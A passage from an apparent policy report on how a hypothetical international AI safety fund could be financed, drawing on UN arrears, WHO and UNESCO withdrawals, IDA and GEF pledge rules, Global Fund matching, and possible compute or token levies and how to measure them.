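The United States owed 68 percent of the $6.4 billion total and China owed 20 percent. China usually pays in instalments over the year, so much of its April debt would be paid late. The American debt is older and has several causes. *United Nations Issues* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, points to a 1994 law that caps American payments at 25 percent of the peacekeeping budget. The UN charges 26.15 percent. On a budget of $5.4 billion, that gap alone adds about $62 million to the debt every year. The State Department also pays some bills a year late, a practice the Service traces to President Reagan's decision to withhold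 money in the 1980s.

The US government has also refused to pay for particular UN activities. These "policy-based withholdings", as it calls them, came to about $153 million by August 2026, including $10.6 million for the Human Rights Council, according to Pamuk and Farge (2026), in *Exclusive-US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*. The UN sends a single bill for its whole regular budget, but a government can still subtract the items it objects to.

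In 2025 the Trump administration went further and paid the UN nothing, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes*. It paid about $160 million in February 2026. In April, Washington told the UN that it would release the billions it owed only if the organisation cut costs and curbed China's influence, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026). The UN's spokesman was right to reply that assessed contributions are treaty obligations and that no member can attach conditions to them (China Daily, *UN tells US assessed dues are not up for negotiation*, 2026), but Washington still had the money.

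By then the United States was close to losing its vote in the UN General Assembly. In *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, published in his newsletter casquebleu (2025), former UN official Eugene Chen estimated that American arrears could pass $5.3 billion in 2026 and that the government would have to pay perhaps $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027. He thought it very unlikely to pay that much. The United States would still have had its veto, because a country that loses its Assembly vote keeps its seat on the Security Council.

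The United States paid the UN $102 million for peacekeeping and $725 million for the regular budget in September, a few days before world leaders met in New York, according to Reuters' *US pays $926 million to UN, easing its debt dispute*. The headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The UN's spokesman confirmed that the United States was no longer in danger of losing its vote in 2027. Together with February's money, the reported payments total about $990 million, almost exactly what Chen had said it would take.

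The amount and timing suggest that Article 19 had some effect, but it may not have been the only reason for the payment. An American official had tied any payment to continued UN reforms, and the UN had by then cut its 2026 budget by 9.2 percent. President Trump was also about to address the Assembly.

The payment barely reduced the debt because new peacekeeping bills arrived in the meantime. The United States owed $4.29 billion on the two main budgets at the end of April and still owed $4.26 billion at the end of September. Two years of American contributions at 2026 rates come to roughly $4.3 billion, so the country had paid little more than it needed to stay near the limit. If the US Treasury borrows at 4 percent a year, owing the UN $4.26 billion without interest saves it about $170 million a year.

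A two-year limit therefore works like an interest-free loan of two years' contributions. As Chen points out, a member that has used up the loan must pay about a full year's bill every year or lose its vote. The rule can eventually produce steady income from a reluctant payer, but only after large arrears have built up. If the invented AI fund copied Article 19 and billed the United States the capped $300 million a year, it could be short $600 million before any sanction applied. A limit of six months' contributions would reduce that maximum shortfall to $150 million.

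### How unpaid bills become a cash shortage

The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion. Members usually pay most of it eventually, but they pay late, and the budget depends on one member for too large a share. Collections in 2025 were the lowest in seven years, and the year ended with a record $1.57 billion in arrears. In January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres warned members of "imminent financial collapse" in a letter quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026).

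By the end of April, 106 UN members had paid in full, more than at the same point in any of the previous 20 years. But the UN still had only enough cash to meet its legal obligations until the middle of August, and savings extended that by about two weeks. "September, money is gone," the UN's controller told reporters on 1 July, according to Bloomberg's *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026). He planned to fund the September gathering of world leaders by holding back other payments.

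When cash is short, the UN pays salaries, leases and signed contracts first because it owes them by law, and it cuts work that managers can postpone. Human Rights Watch's *UN takes key step to ease financial crisis fueled by US China* (2026) reports that the UN started to cut peacekeeping spending by 15 percent and that its human rights work, which already had little money, suffered disproportionately. The invented AI fund would likewise keep paying its evaluators and delay new grants for alignment research, even though research is the part of its work that gains most from starting early.

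One of the UN's rules made the shortage worse. At the end of a budget period, the organisation had to return unspent money to its members as credits against future bills, even money it had never received. Pollard expected the rule to cost about $1.3 billion in 2027.

The rule's effect compounds quickly. Suppose the invented fund budgets $1 billion every year and its members always pay 80 percent of their bills. In the first year it collects and spends $800 million, then owes members a credit for the $200 million it never collected. The second year's bills therefore fall to $800 million, and members pay $640 million. By the third year the fund collects only $512 million, although members still pay the same share of their bills.

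On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN now returns only money that it received and did not use. Under this rule, the invented fund would still collect $800 million in the third year. The change keeps one year's shortage from adding to the next, but it brings in nothing from members that do not pay. Ronny Patz, a specialist in UN finance, told Pamuk and Farge that even with a large American payment the UN would get through the year with no reserves.

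### Leaving with the bill unpaid

A government that dislikes its dues can also withdraw from the treaty. Under the general law of treaties, withdrawal ends a country's future obligations but does not cancel those it already has. In practice, the old debt becomes even harder to collect, because a former member has no vote or services to lose. This is now a pressing problem for UN agencies. In January 2026, President Trump instructed the US government to stop participating in or funding 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN entities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

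The United States left the WHO the same month. The WHO's constitution has no clause on withdrawal, but when Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations for the organisation's current financial year in full. President Trump gave notice in January 2025. A year later, the WHO counted roughly $260 million in unpaid American dues for 2024 and 2025. US officials answered that the 1948 law did not make payment a condition of leaving, and the WHO had no court in which to contest that reading.

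This happened while the WHO was trying to depend more on compulsory dues. In 2022 its members agreed to raise assessed contributions, then less than a fifth of its income, to half of the core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved a 20 percent increase in 2023 and another in 2025. The plan protects the WHO against donors who change their minds about voluntary contributions, but it also raises the amount a member saves by leaving.

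When a member that pays 22 percent of the dues leaves, the others have to pay 28 percent more to keep the total the same. If the United States paid the capped share of 30 percent in the hypothetical fund and then left, the others would have to pay 43 percent more.

A former member that wants to return may agree to pay its old debt. The United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 2011, because American law forbade funding a UN agency that admitted Palestine as a member. It lost its vote there in 2013 and left at the end of 2018, owing more than $600 million. When it rejoined in 2023, it agreed to pay off the debt over several years. UNESCO got that promise more than a decade after the payments stopped, and only because a later president valued membership. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave again.

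### Why some organisations collect most of what they bill

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, has a much better record. It pays developing countries the extra cost of replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developed countries finance it and use the UN scale to divide the bill. The parties agree on a total every three years, and for 2024 to 2026 they set it at $965 million, or about $320 million a year. Since 1991, governments have paid well over nine-tenths of what they agreed to contribute. Russia and other former Soviet bloc countries owe most of the old arrears. Their economies collapsed in the 1990s, when their assessments were still based on better years.

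The fund has no court to enforce payment, yet most donors pay. The protocol's ban on trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty may help explain why. It gave governments a strong reason to join, and it keeps donors in the treaty. But the ban does not apply to a member merely because it is behind on its contributions, so it has less to do with whether donors pay on time.

A more direct reason is that the treaty links donors' money to developing countries' compliance. A developing country that cannot phase out a chemical because promised support has not arrived may notify the other parties. The parties cannot use the treaty's compliance procedure against it while they consider the case. A donor that withholds money therefore weakens its claim that other countries should stop damaging the ozone layer. Donors can also spend up to a fifth of their contributions on bilateral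 projects, and some of the replacement chemicals came from companies in donor countries.

The sums are also small, which must help, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The United States could easily have afforded the $44 million it owed the UN's tribunals in April 2026 and the $10.6 million it withheld from the Human Rights Council. At least for a rich country, whether the government wants the work done seems to matter more than the size of the bill.

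The European Union is the main example of dues that a court can enforce. Its members collect customs duties for it, keep a quarter to cover their costs and hand over the rest. They also make payments based mainly on national income. The EU calls this income its "own resources" because members owe it by law without a new decision every year. A member that pays late owes interest, at a rate that rises by a quarter of a percentage point for every month of delay. If a member disputes what it owes, the European Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can fine a member that ignores a judgment.

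In March 2022 the Court of Justice found that British customs officers had let importers undervalue Chinese textiles and shoes for years, so the EU received too little duty. By early 2023 Britain had paid about £2.3 billion, including interest, although it had left the EU three years before. The withdrawal agreement had kept Britain's earlier obligations and the court's jurisdiction over them in force, and Britain still needed a working relationship with its largest trading partner. When the United States left the WHO, the organization had no comparable legal power or economic leverage over it.

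The EU can also deduct what a member owes from what it pays that member. When Poland refused to pay daily fines that the court had imposed over an open-pit coal mine, the Commission deducted them from Poland's EU funds in 2022. Only an organisation that sends its members money can do this, and it works best against members that receive a lot.

CERN's suspension of Greece's fees in 2011 shows how to treat a member that wants to pay but can't. Without the suspension, Greece could have lost its membership for not paying, or closed its research institutes to pay the fees, which would have left its physicists with little use for membership. Curl concludes that an AI organisation would need a financial cushion to offer the same relief, and might otherwise shut out poorer countries. CERN could do this more easily for Greece, a small contributor, than it could have for Germany.

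These cases suggest that a member is likely to pay a treaty debt if it wants something the organisation can withhold, or if a court can rule on the debt and the member has too much at stake to defy the ruling. The Multilateral Fund meets the first condition and the EU meets both. The UN's regular budget meets the first for Dominica, which presumably values its vote more than $20,580, but only partly for the United States.

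### What an AI safety body could withhold

Curl suggests that an AI organisation could suspend a debtor's access to scientific reports, political meetings, model evaluations, emergency assistance or compute. These suspensions would differ greatly in whom they hurt.

| What the body withholds | Who would feel it most | Risk to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the budget, senior posts and testing standards | Countries with large AI companies | Low, if the country keeps its seat in technical meetings |
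| New research grants and the hosting of facilities | Countries with strong research institutes | Moderate, because useful projects may stop |
| Shared compute | Countries with few advanced chips | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Subsidised model tests | AI developers in the debtor country | High if a model goes untested, low if the developer pays for the test |
| Warnings of incidents and dangerous capabilities | The debtor and everyone its AI systems can affect | Very high |

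Cutting off access to the fund's compute for nonpayment would have the least effect on the members whose money matters most. The United States, which would owe $300 million, has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute and would hardly miss the fund's chips. A university in a country that owes little and has few chips might have to end its project.

A vote on testing standards would matter more to a major AI power, because the standards would shape how its companies develop and release models. The suspended vote would have to cover decisions the country cares about. Article 19 applies only to the General Assembly, so the United States would keep its veto in the Security Council, where it has more power. An AI body with a similar small council would have to suspend votes there too. Any major power would probably resist that clause before signing, so the founders might have to choose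 between a strong sanction and full membership.

The 1964 crisis suggests that if a sanction needs a vote, governments may choose not to apply it to a powerful debtor. An AI treaty could make the sanction automatic after six months and require a vote only to waive it. Members that cannot pay, as Greece could not, could then ask for a payment plan.

The fund could also use the EU's method of deduction. If American researchers were due to receive $120 million of the fund's $500 million for grants and compute, it could withhold their new awards until the US government paid. That would recover at most 40 percent of the annual American bill, and it would hurt scientists who had no part in the decision not to pay. Continuing to fund current projects would limit the harm and avoid wasting what the fund had already spent on them.

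Refusing to test a debtor's models would be the worst way to collect the money. A dangerous model from a country that does not pay can help someone build a weapon in any country its users can reach. If a test showed that the model gave such help, the fund would need to tell the developer, the debtor's government and the other members at once. A treaty could bar the fund's managers from delaying a warning over an unpaid bill and let the testing team keep working with the debtor's regulators even while the debtor had no vote.

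## Voluntary pledges and how they become cash

A government that breaks a pledge owes nothing unless it has also signed a binding agreement. Large voluntary funds therefore try to turn each pledge into a legal commitment before they promise the money to anyone else. Two of them, the International Development Association (IDA) and the Global Environment Facility (GEF), have especially detailed rules. IDA is the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. The GEF pays for environmental projects in developing countries, with the World Bank as its trustee.

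### One pledge from announcement to cash

Suppose a government pledges $400 million over four years to the hypothetical AI fund, which has copied the GEF's rules. Donors usually meet four times to negotiate what the money is for and how much to raise, and they announce their pledges at the last meeting. GEF donors pledged an initial $3.9 billion for the ninth round, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, according to the GEF's *Countries pledge $3.9 billion to Global Environment Facility towards ambitious ninth replenishment* (2026). That is 16 percent less than the $4.64 billion in new contributions for the previous round. After pledging, a government can still change its mind, and the fund can't yet spend any of the money.

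The government then needs approval at home. Donors obtain parliamentary or budget approval before they deposit an instrument of commitment, the document in which they promise to pay a stated sum, according to a planning note by the GEF (2025). This can take months. In March 2018, more than eight months after IDA's 18th round had begun, Luxembourg's government asked parliament to approve its part in the round (Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies, *Projet de loi approuvant la participation du Grand-Duché de Luxembourg*, 2018).

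In a paper on the ninth round's finances, the GEF (2025) describes an instrument of commitment as a legally binding obligation to pay the full amount. A government that can't yet promise everything may instead deposit a qualified instrument, which commits part of the money firmly and makes the rest depend on an appropriation. The government in the example might commit $100 million firmly and qualify the other $300 million. It would have to use its "best efforts" to get the $300 million approved in time, but its legislature could still refuse.

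Under the draft resolution for the ninth round (GEF, 2025), donors pay in four equal instalments, due by 30 November each year from 2026 to 2029. If the trustee agrees, a donor can pay as late as the following 30 June and still count as on time. Donors can pay in cash or with a promissory note that earns no interest and that the fund cannot sell to a bank. The fund can demand cash for the note at any time, but it normally follows an encashment schedule, a timetable for turning notes into cash as projects need money.

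The ninth round's schedule runs for ten years. In the first four, the fund draws 2, 8, 11 and 16 percent of each contribution. On this schedule, the AI fund would receive $8 million of the $400 million pledge in the first year and a total of $148 million by the end of the four-year round. The remaining $252 million would arrive over the next six years.

This works for an established fund because it is still cashing notes from earlier rounds. If every round were the same size and followed this schedule, the GEF would receive between 24 and 26 percent of a round's value each year. A new AI fund would have no earlier notes to cash. If all its donors paid this way, a $4 billion round would bring in $80 million in its first year, less than a tenth of what the fund needs. It could still use promissory notes, but it would have to cash them much faster to pay its evaluators' salaries.

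### When the fund may promise the money to others

A fund commits money when it signs a grant or contract, often years before it pays the last bill. IDA and the GEF allow commitments at different points.

| What the donor has done | Who can still stop or delay the money | What IDA may commit | What the GEF may commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced a pledge | The government | Nothing | Nothing |
| Deposited a qualified instrument | The legislature, for the qualified part | The firm part | Nothing yet |
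| Deposited an unqualified instrument | A government willing to break a binding promise | The full amount | Nothing yet |
| Deposited a promissory note | A finance ministry that delays encashment | The full amount | The value of the note |
| Paid cash | Nobody | The full amount | The cash |

The IDA column applies once a round has taken effect. This happens when donors have signed for 60 percent of the expected contributions (IDA 2025), which protects early signers from being almost alone in the round. Before that, IDA may use a third of each signed contribution unless the donor objects. The GEF also requires 60 percent, but it can call for a quarter of each signed contribution early, once donors with 20 percent of the total have signed.

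Both organisations count qualified instruments towards the 60 percent, including the part that a legislature has yet to approve. A round can therefore begin while much of its money is still uncertain. If one donor had pledged 40 percent of the AI fund's budget but had not signed, the round could begin only if every other donor had signed.

IDA's rule lets work start sooner, but it exposes the fund to donors that sign and then pay late. IDA can take that risk more easily than most funds because it also receives loan repayments and borrows on capital markets. A fund that relies only on grants would be safer with the GEF's rule.

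### What a late donor risks

The GEF's sanctions are mild. If a payment is 30 days late, the trustee sends a reminder. If the money still hasn't arrived 30 days before the next council meeting, the responsible minister has to explain the delay in writing. The draft resolution does not let the trustee impose financial penalties. In a formal council vote, a donor's weight depends on what it has paid, but the council normally decides by consensus. IDA reduces a donor's votes in proportion to the value of the missing payment and restores them when the donor pays what it owes.

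Donors that pay early can also pay less or get credit for a larger contribution. The GEF uses a discount rate of 2.3 percent a year to compare early and late payments. Instead of paying $100 million over ten years, a donor could pay about $89 million at the start and still get credit for the full $100 million. It could also pay the full $100 million at the start and have the GEF record a larger contribution.

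Despite the weak penalties, most donors pay. In December 2025, the trustee estimated that $271 million in unpaid contributions would carry over into the ninth round. Of this, $31 million was from instruments that Russia, Nigeria, Greece and Portugal had never deposited for earlier rounds. The other $240 million was in arrears, and the United States owed all but $1.6 million of it. It owed $150 million from the eighth round, about 3 percent of that round's new contributions, and $88 million from the second round, which ended in 2002.

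The GEF includes such debts in its spending targets. In another paper for the ninth round, the GEF (2025) concedes that this can leave a shortfall at the end of a round, but argues that visible demand for the money encourages donors to pay. The practice is fairly safe because the council approves projects only from money the fund has, so unpaid pledges lead to fewer projects but not to broken contracts.

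A pledge can weaken quickly before anyone signs it, as happened in IDA's 21st round. Britain promised £1.98 billion, 40 percent more than in the previous round, according to Portugal Global's *The United Kingdom announces early and increased pledge to IDA21*. In February 2025, the British government announced a large cut in foreign aid to pay for defence. By March, IDA had marked the British pledge as under review, along with the $4 billion that President Biden had pledged before leaving office. IDA expected up to $23.7 billion from donors and hoped to use that money to provide up to $100 billion in financing, so each missing dollar could cost poor countries about four dollars of support.

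### Letting other donors hold back

A hold-back clause puts more pressure on a large donor by letting the others restrict the use of their money until that donor delivers. The GEF's second round had one, which appears in the *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2011). It applied to any donor that had deposited a qualified instrument and was contributing more than 20 percent of the total. The drafters evidently had the United States in mind. A donor covered by the clause had to make half of its contribution unconditional by 30 November 1999, three-quarters a year later and all of it by November 2001.

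If the large donor missed a deadline, the trustee had to tell the other donors. Each then had 30 days to order the trustee not to commit its own next instalment to new projects while, and to the extent that, the large donor's money remained conditional. The held-back money stayed with the fund. A donor that stayed silent gave up this right for that deadline.

Suppose the AI fund has a similar clause and its largest donor is due to provide $200 million of the $1 billion budget, but the donor's legislature approves only half of that. Without the clause, the fund could still commit $900 million. If every other donor used the clause to hold back half of its money too, the fund could commit only $500 million.

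The clause gives the other donors some protection against paying a larger share than they expected. A donor that gives $80 million expects to pay for 8 percent of the work. Without the clause, it would pay for almost 9 percent of a smaller programme. With it, the fund would use only $40 million of the donor's money, which would still be 8 percent of the total. The clause also gives the fund's supporters an argument in the large donor's legislature, since approving the missing $100 million would release $400 million from other countries. But a government that wanted the fund to do less could use the same clause to reduce the fund's usable money by five times the amount it withheld.

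Under full proportional hold-back, the smaller the defaulting donor, the more money it blocks relative to what it withholds. A donor that provides 40 percent of the budget can block two and a half times what it withholds, and one that provides 5 percent could block 20 times what it withholds. This is a good reason to apply such a clause only to the largest donors.

Despite the clause, the United States still owes $88 million from that round. The GEF's draft for the ninth round has no such clause. IDA's rules on when it may use contributions don't have one either, in its 21st round or in *Additions to Resources*, the resolution for its 20th.

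### Pledges that the United States withdrew

The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, has had more trouble with its largest donor. For its first round, which began in 2015, governments pledged $10.3 billion, including $3 billion from the United States. The fund could start to approve projects once donors had signed agreements for half of the pledges, which happened in May 2015 when Japan signed for $1.5 billion. Donors eventually signed for nearly all of the pledges, but the American payments still depended on money being available.

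The Obama administration paid $1 billion in two instalments, the second three days before it left office. President Trump stopped the payments in June 2017. By the end of the round, the fund had about $8.3 billion in confirmed contributions, and the missing American $2 billion accounted for almost all of the shortfall against pledges. The Biden administration paid another $1 billion in 2023 and pledged $3 billion for the third round, which runs from 2024 to 2027. In early 2025 the Trump administration cancelled everything still unpaid, and in January 2026 it withdrew from the fund.

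| United States and the Green Climate Fund, in billions of dollars | Pledged | Paid | Cancelled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First round | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Second round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third round | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **6** | **2** | **4** |

The cancellation cut the third round's pledges from about $12.8 billion to $9.8 billion. The United States paid only under presidents who supported the fund, so a four-year American pledge was unreliable beyond the next election.

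The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has had steadier American support, but it too has had to cut grants. In 2022, donors pledged $15.7 billion for the next three years, including $6 billion from the United States. Congress appropriated $2 billion for 2023 and $1.65 billion for each of the next two years, a total of $5.3 billion, so $700 million of the pledge was never appropriated. The government can also be slow to pay what Congress has appropriated. In mid-2025, with a large part of the pledged money still unpaid, the Global Fund cut $1.43 billion from grants that countries were already using, about 11 percent of what it had allocated to them.

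Donors then pledged $11.34 billion for the following round, against a target of $18 billion, at a summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, although some, including France, had yet to announce a figure. The United States reduced its pledge from $6 billion to $4.6 billion, Britain from £1 billion to £850 million and Germany from €1.3 billion to €1 billion. Each pledge must still go through the steps at which the previous round lost part of its money.

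### Matching pledges

The American pledge to the Global Fund is also conditional. A law Congress passed in 2003 and renewed several times limited US contributions to 33 percent of the total from all donors. In effect, the United States pays one dollar for every two from others, and its 2025 pledge kept that ratio.

A match like this can make paying worthwhile for a donor that would otherwise free-ride. In the earlier example of two countries, each could spend $100 million on a testing programme that brought it only $70 million in benefits. Suppose a third country adds 50 cents to every dollar. Country A's $100 million now buys $150 million of testing. If the benefits grow in proportion, A receives $105 million in benefits, so it gains by paying. With these numbers, any match above about 43 cents per dollar would make paying worthwhile.

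The match changes A's decision only if A believes that the third country would keep its money if A did not pay. The amount required from other donors also has to be achievable. In 2022, the United States pledged $6 billion to the Global Fund, and matching it in full required $12 billion from other donors. Canada, Germany and Japan each raised their pledges by about 30 percent, but donors other than the United States pledged only $9.7 billion in total. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, since the Global Fund had asked every donor for about 30 percent more.

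The same rule increases the Global Fund's loss when another donor withdraws. At the Johannesburg summit, donors other than the United States pledged about $6.7 billion. Applied to that round alone, the ratio would release about $3.4 billion of the American $4.6 billion, and the remaining $1.2 billion would depend on further pledges from others. Until those donors' pledges reached $9.2 billion, every $100 million that one of them cut would cost the Global Fund $150 million.

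Several such limits in one fund would compound each other. Suppose one donor will pay no more than a third of the AI fund's total and another no more than a fifth. Together they pay $533 million of the $1 billion, and donors without conditions pay $467 million. If the unconditional donors cut their payments by $100 million, both limits fall, and each limited donor's reduction lowers the total further, which lowers the other's limit again. The fund ends up with about $786 million, which is $214 million less than before.

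An all-or-nothing condition can be worse. If a donor pledged $100 million on the condition that the others raised $900 million, and they raised only $890 million, the fund would lose the whole $100 million because of a $10 million shortfall. A match that grows with each dollar the others raise avoids this.

Without such a rule, it is less clear that one donor's exit leads the others to leave. The United States stopped paying the Green Climate Fund and pledged nothing for its second round, but other donors pledged about $9.8 billion in October 2019. Britain, Germany, Norway and Sweden were among those that doubled their earlier pledges. In 2025, Britain and Germany did cut their pledges to the Global Fund when the United States did, but both were under pressure at home to save money, so this is weak evidence that the American cut caused theirs.

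### A donor at 40 percent that pays half, a year late

Now suppose that one government has pledged $400 million of the AI fund's $1 billion budget for a year and pays only $200 million, 12 months late. All other donors pay their $600 million on time. The result depends on whether the fund has a hold-back clause and which money it covers. This table gives the money available for the year's work, in millions of dollars:

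| Hold-back rule | On the due date | One year later | Still missing or blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 600 | 800 | 200 |
| Other donors may hold back research money only | 500 | 750 | 250 |
| Other donors may hold back everything | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Without a hold-back clause, the fund could pay for all of its testing, monitoring and scientific assessment, which cost $500 million. It would have $100 million left for research, a fifth of what it had planned. A year later, it would have another $200 million for research.

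If the other donors could hold back everything, and all of them did, the fund would have nothing to spend on the due date and would have to stop testing, even though 60 percent of its money was in its account. The GEF's clause was less severe because donors could not use it to hold back the first instalment. The AI fund could instead exempt the $500 million for testing, monitoring and assessment, so that the other donors could hold back only their $100 million for research. Evaluators would keep their jobs, but the late donor would be under less pressure to pay.

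The type of commitment matters too. If the late donor had deposited an unqualified instrument for $400 million and the fund had followed IDA's rule, it could have signed contracts for the full $1 billion. It would have been $400 million short when the bills came due, and $200 million of that would never arrive. With a qualified instrument that made only $200 million firm, the fund would have signed contracts for $800 million. All of the missing cash would eventually arrive, so a reserve or a short loan could cover the gap.

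If the donor behaved this way every year and the fund had no hold-back clause, income would be $600 million in the first year and $800 million each year after that, because each late payment would arrive in time for the next year's budget. This would be workable if the fund's managers planned for $800 million. If they kept planning for the $1 billion that donors had pledged, they would have to cancel work every year.

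In *Financing the AI Triad*, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) studied nine international funds, including the Global Environment Facility, the Green Climate Fund and the Global Fund, to find out how the world might pay for AI development in poorer countries. They recommend replenishments every three to five years, reserves covering 12 months of spending, and a 20 percent cap on any contributor's voting rights. They present these as hypotheses that still need testing on AI funds.

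A limit on votes does not stop a large donor from withholding its money, so a ceiling on its share of the budget would protect the fund better. If the 40 percent donor had pledged only $200 million, and had again paid nothing by the due date and only half of its pledge a year later, the fund would have $800 million on the due date and $900 million a year later. The other donors would first have to contribute another $200 million to make up for the smaller pledge.

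## What a compute levy would charge and how it would be measured

A compute levy would charge companies each time they buy, rent or run AI chips, rather than depend on governments' willingness to contribute from their treasuries. States would still have to agree to collect the money and pass it on, but no legislature would need to vote on the sum every year. The closest working example is a tax on data-centre electricity that the US state of Virginia introduced in July 2026.

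Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the purpose of an AI tax should shape every other choice about it. A tax meant to discourage harm should fall on the harmful activity, at a rate close to the damage each extra unit does, which is hard to estimate. A tax meant to pay for oversight can use a base that only identifies which companies create the need for it, and lawmakers can calculate the rate from the budget. Faivre and Cen cite the US tobacco industry, whose fees help pay for its regulation.

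The hypothetical AI fund only has to raise money, so it can choose a levy base for convenience. It needs a quantity that someone already records, that companies cannot easily move or rename, and that stays fairly steady from year to year.

### Eight possible bases

| What the levy charges | Who hands over the money | What proves the amount | Easiest evasion | What better hardware does to revenue |
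|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at first sale | Chipmaker or importer | Invoices and customs records | Buying through a country outside the levy | A fee per chip falls behind as each chip does more |
| Installed chips | Data-centre owner | Chip register and inspections | Leaving chips off the register | The same, until owners replace old chips with a larger number of new ones |
| Chip-hours rented | Cloud provider | Billing records | Building a private data centre | Falls if faster chips finish the same job sooner |
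| Operations used in training | AI developer | Training logs and cloud records | Under-reporting, or splitting a run to stay below a threshold | Rises if cheaper operations lead to larger runs |
| Tokens billed | AI company or its cloud provider | Usage logs and customers' bills | Running an open model in-house | A percentage falls with token prices, a fixed fee rises with use |
| Data-centre electricity | Electricity supplier | Electricity meter | Moving to another state or country | Falls for each operation, may rise in total |
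| Company revenue | AI company | Audited accounts | Booking AI sales under another product | Follows sales |
| Auctioned training permits | Developer, to the permit authority | Auction record | Staying just below the size limit | Rises if more developers can afford large runs |

A levy on chips is easiest to collect at first sale, because only a few companies make advanced ones and customs officers already record shipments. But the fund would receive one payment for a chip that works for years, so its income would rise and fall with new orders. An annual charge on installed chips would be steadier. The October 2025 estimate puts the world's stock at about 1.44 million H100-equivalents, so raising $1 billion a year would take a charge of about $694 on each. An annual charge would also need a chip registry like the one Belfield proposes. Ansari (2026) judges in *Hardware-Level Governance of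 AI Compute* that a chip registry needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

Cloud providers already bill customers for chip-hours, so their invoices could also serve as tax records. If customers rented all 1.44 million chips around the clock, a charge of 8 cents an hour would raise the $1 billion. If they rented half of them, the charge would have to be 16 cents. The main weakness, which Faivre and Cen identify, is that a large company can avoid the charge by building its own data centres. Lawmakers could also charge companies for using their own chips, but with no rental price to take a percentage of, they would have to set a fixed sum per hour. As chips got faster, that sum would raise less for each unit of computing. If a new chip did in one hour what an old one did in two, the same job would bring in half as much.

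Company revenue has the best records because accountants already check it, but there would be disputes over how much of it comes from AI. A search engine that shows AI summaries next to advertisements earns money from both, and its invoices don't separate the two. Faivre and Cen suggest that lawmakers could tax all the data-centre activity of any company that advertises an AI product. At a rate below 1 percent, few companies would stop advertising AI to avoid the levy, though some might stop exaggerating their use of it.

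With auctioned permits, the authority would fix the number of large training runs and developers would bid for the right to conduct them. Suppose it offers 20 permits a year, developers bid for 30, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. If that bid is $50 million, the auction raises $1 billion. If developers want only 20 permits, they don't have to outbid each other, so the price drops to the authority's minimum. A minimum of $10 million would raise $200 million. Few companies train the largest models, so they might also agree to bid low. The authority would be tempted to choose the number of permits that raises the most money instead of a safe number.

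### Counting operations

A charge on training operations would come closest to the activity that worries governments. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Suppose developers worldwide use 5 × 10^27 operations for training in a year, the equivalent of 500 runs of that size. A charge of $2 million for every 10^25 operations would then raise $1 billion. The rate would need frequent revision. Ansari cites an estimate that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months. If total training grew at that pace, the same rate would raise $4 billion a year later.

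The harder problem is verifying how much compute companies use. Ansari finds that compute rules in the EU and the United States relied on figures that companies reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. President Trump revoked the order containing the US rules in 2025.

A meter on the chip would solve this if it existed. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and a company that controls the chip's low-level software could interfere with them. One proposed design would work like a prepaid electricity meter, so developers would have to pay before they computed and could not build up arrears. Thousands of tiny security circuits, together taking up less than 1 percent of an H100's area, would each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. The chip would stop working properly when the allowance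 ran out. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it would check all data going into and out of the AI chip. Nobody has published a measurement of how much these checks would slow the chip.

Ansari reports that no working prototype of such a meter exists. He uses an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that another four years would pass before enough chips carried it. If the firms started at the end of 2026, a fund could rely on the meters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

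Until then, auditors would have to estimate operations from cloud records by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the speed each chip actually reached. For example, 10,000 chips running for 100 days at 4 × 10^14 operations per second each would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would owe about $7 million. If the developer claimed that each chip had reached only 3 × 10^14, it would owe a quarter less, and an outsider would struggle to prove the claim wrong.

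Software can help tell AI training from other computing work. According to Ansari, classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their jobs, and one cloud provider's records do not show what a customer runs elsewhere. Power meters work at any site but cannot distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation.

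If the levy exempts small training runs, developers can also avoid it by splitting a large run into smaller ones. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have split the training of BLOOM, an openly released language model, into 58 runs of 10^22 operations each. A flat charge on every operation would remove the incentive to split runs, but the fund would then have to bill every university laboratory, most of them for trivial sums.

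A levy needs less protection against tampering than an arms-control treaty does. Ansari argues that, for companies, security only has to make evasion more expensive than compliance. If the levy cost $694 a year per chip, hardly any company would pay a laboratory to open its chips and alter the meters one by one. A flaw in the software would be a greater threat, because a company could exploit it on every chip at once.

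### Charging for tokens

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing the use of finished models instead. They want to protect government budgets in case AI replaces workers who pay income tax, but the same method could finance a safety fund. In their example, an AI company that charges $1 for tokens owes 10 cents under a 10 percent tax. The money goes to the country where the customer uses the model, even if the data centre is abroad. Small AI companies pay nothing, and neither does a business that uses AI to supply another business.

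The cloud provider that runs the model would stand between the AI company and the tax authority. The procedure has five steps:

1. The cloud provider keeps its own record of the tokens that the model processes.
2. It compares this record with the number the AI company reports, without looking inside the model.
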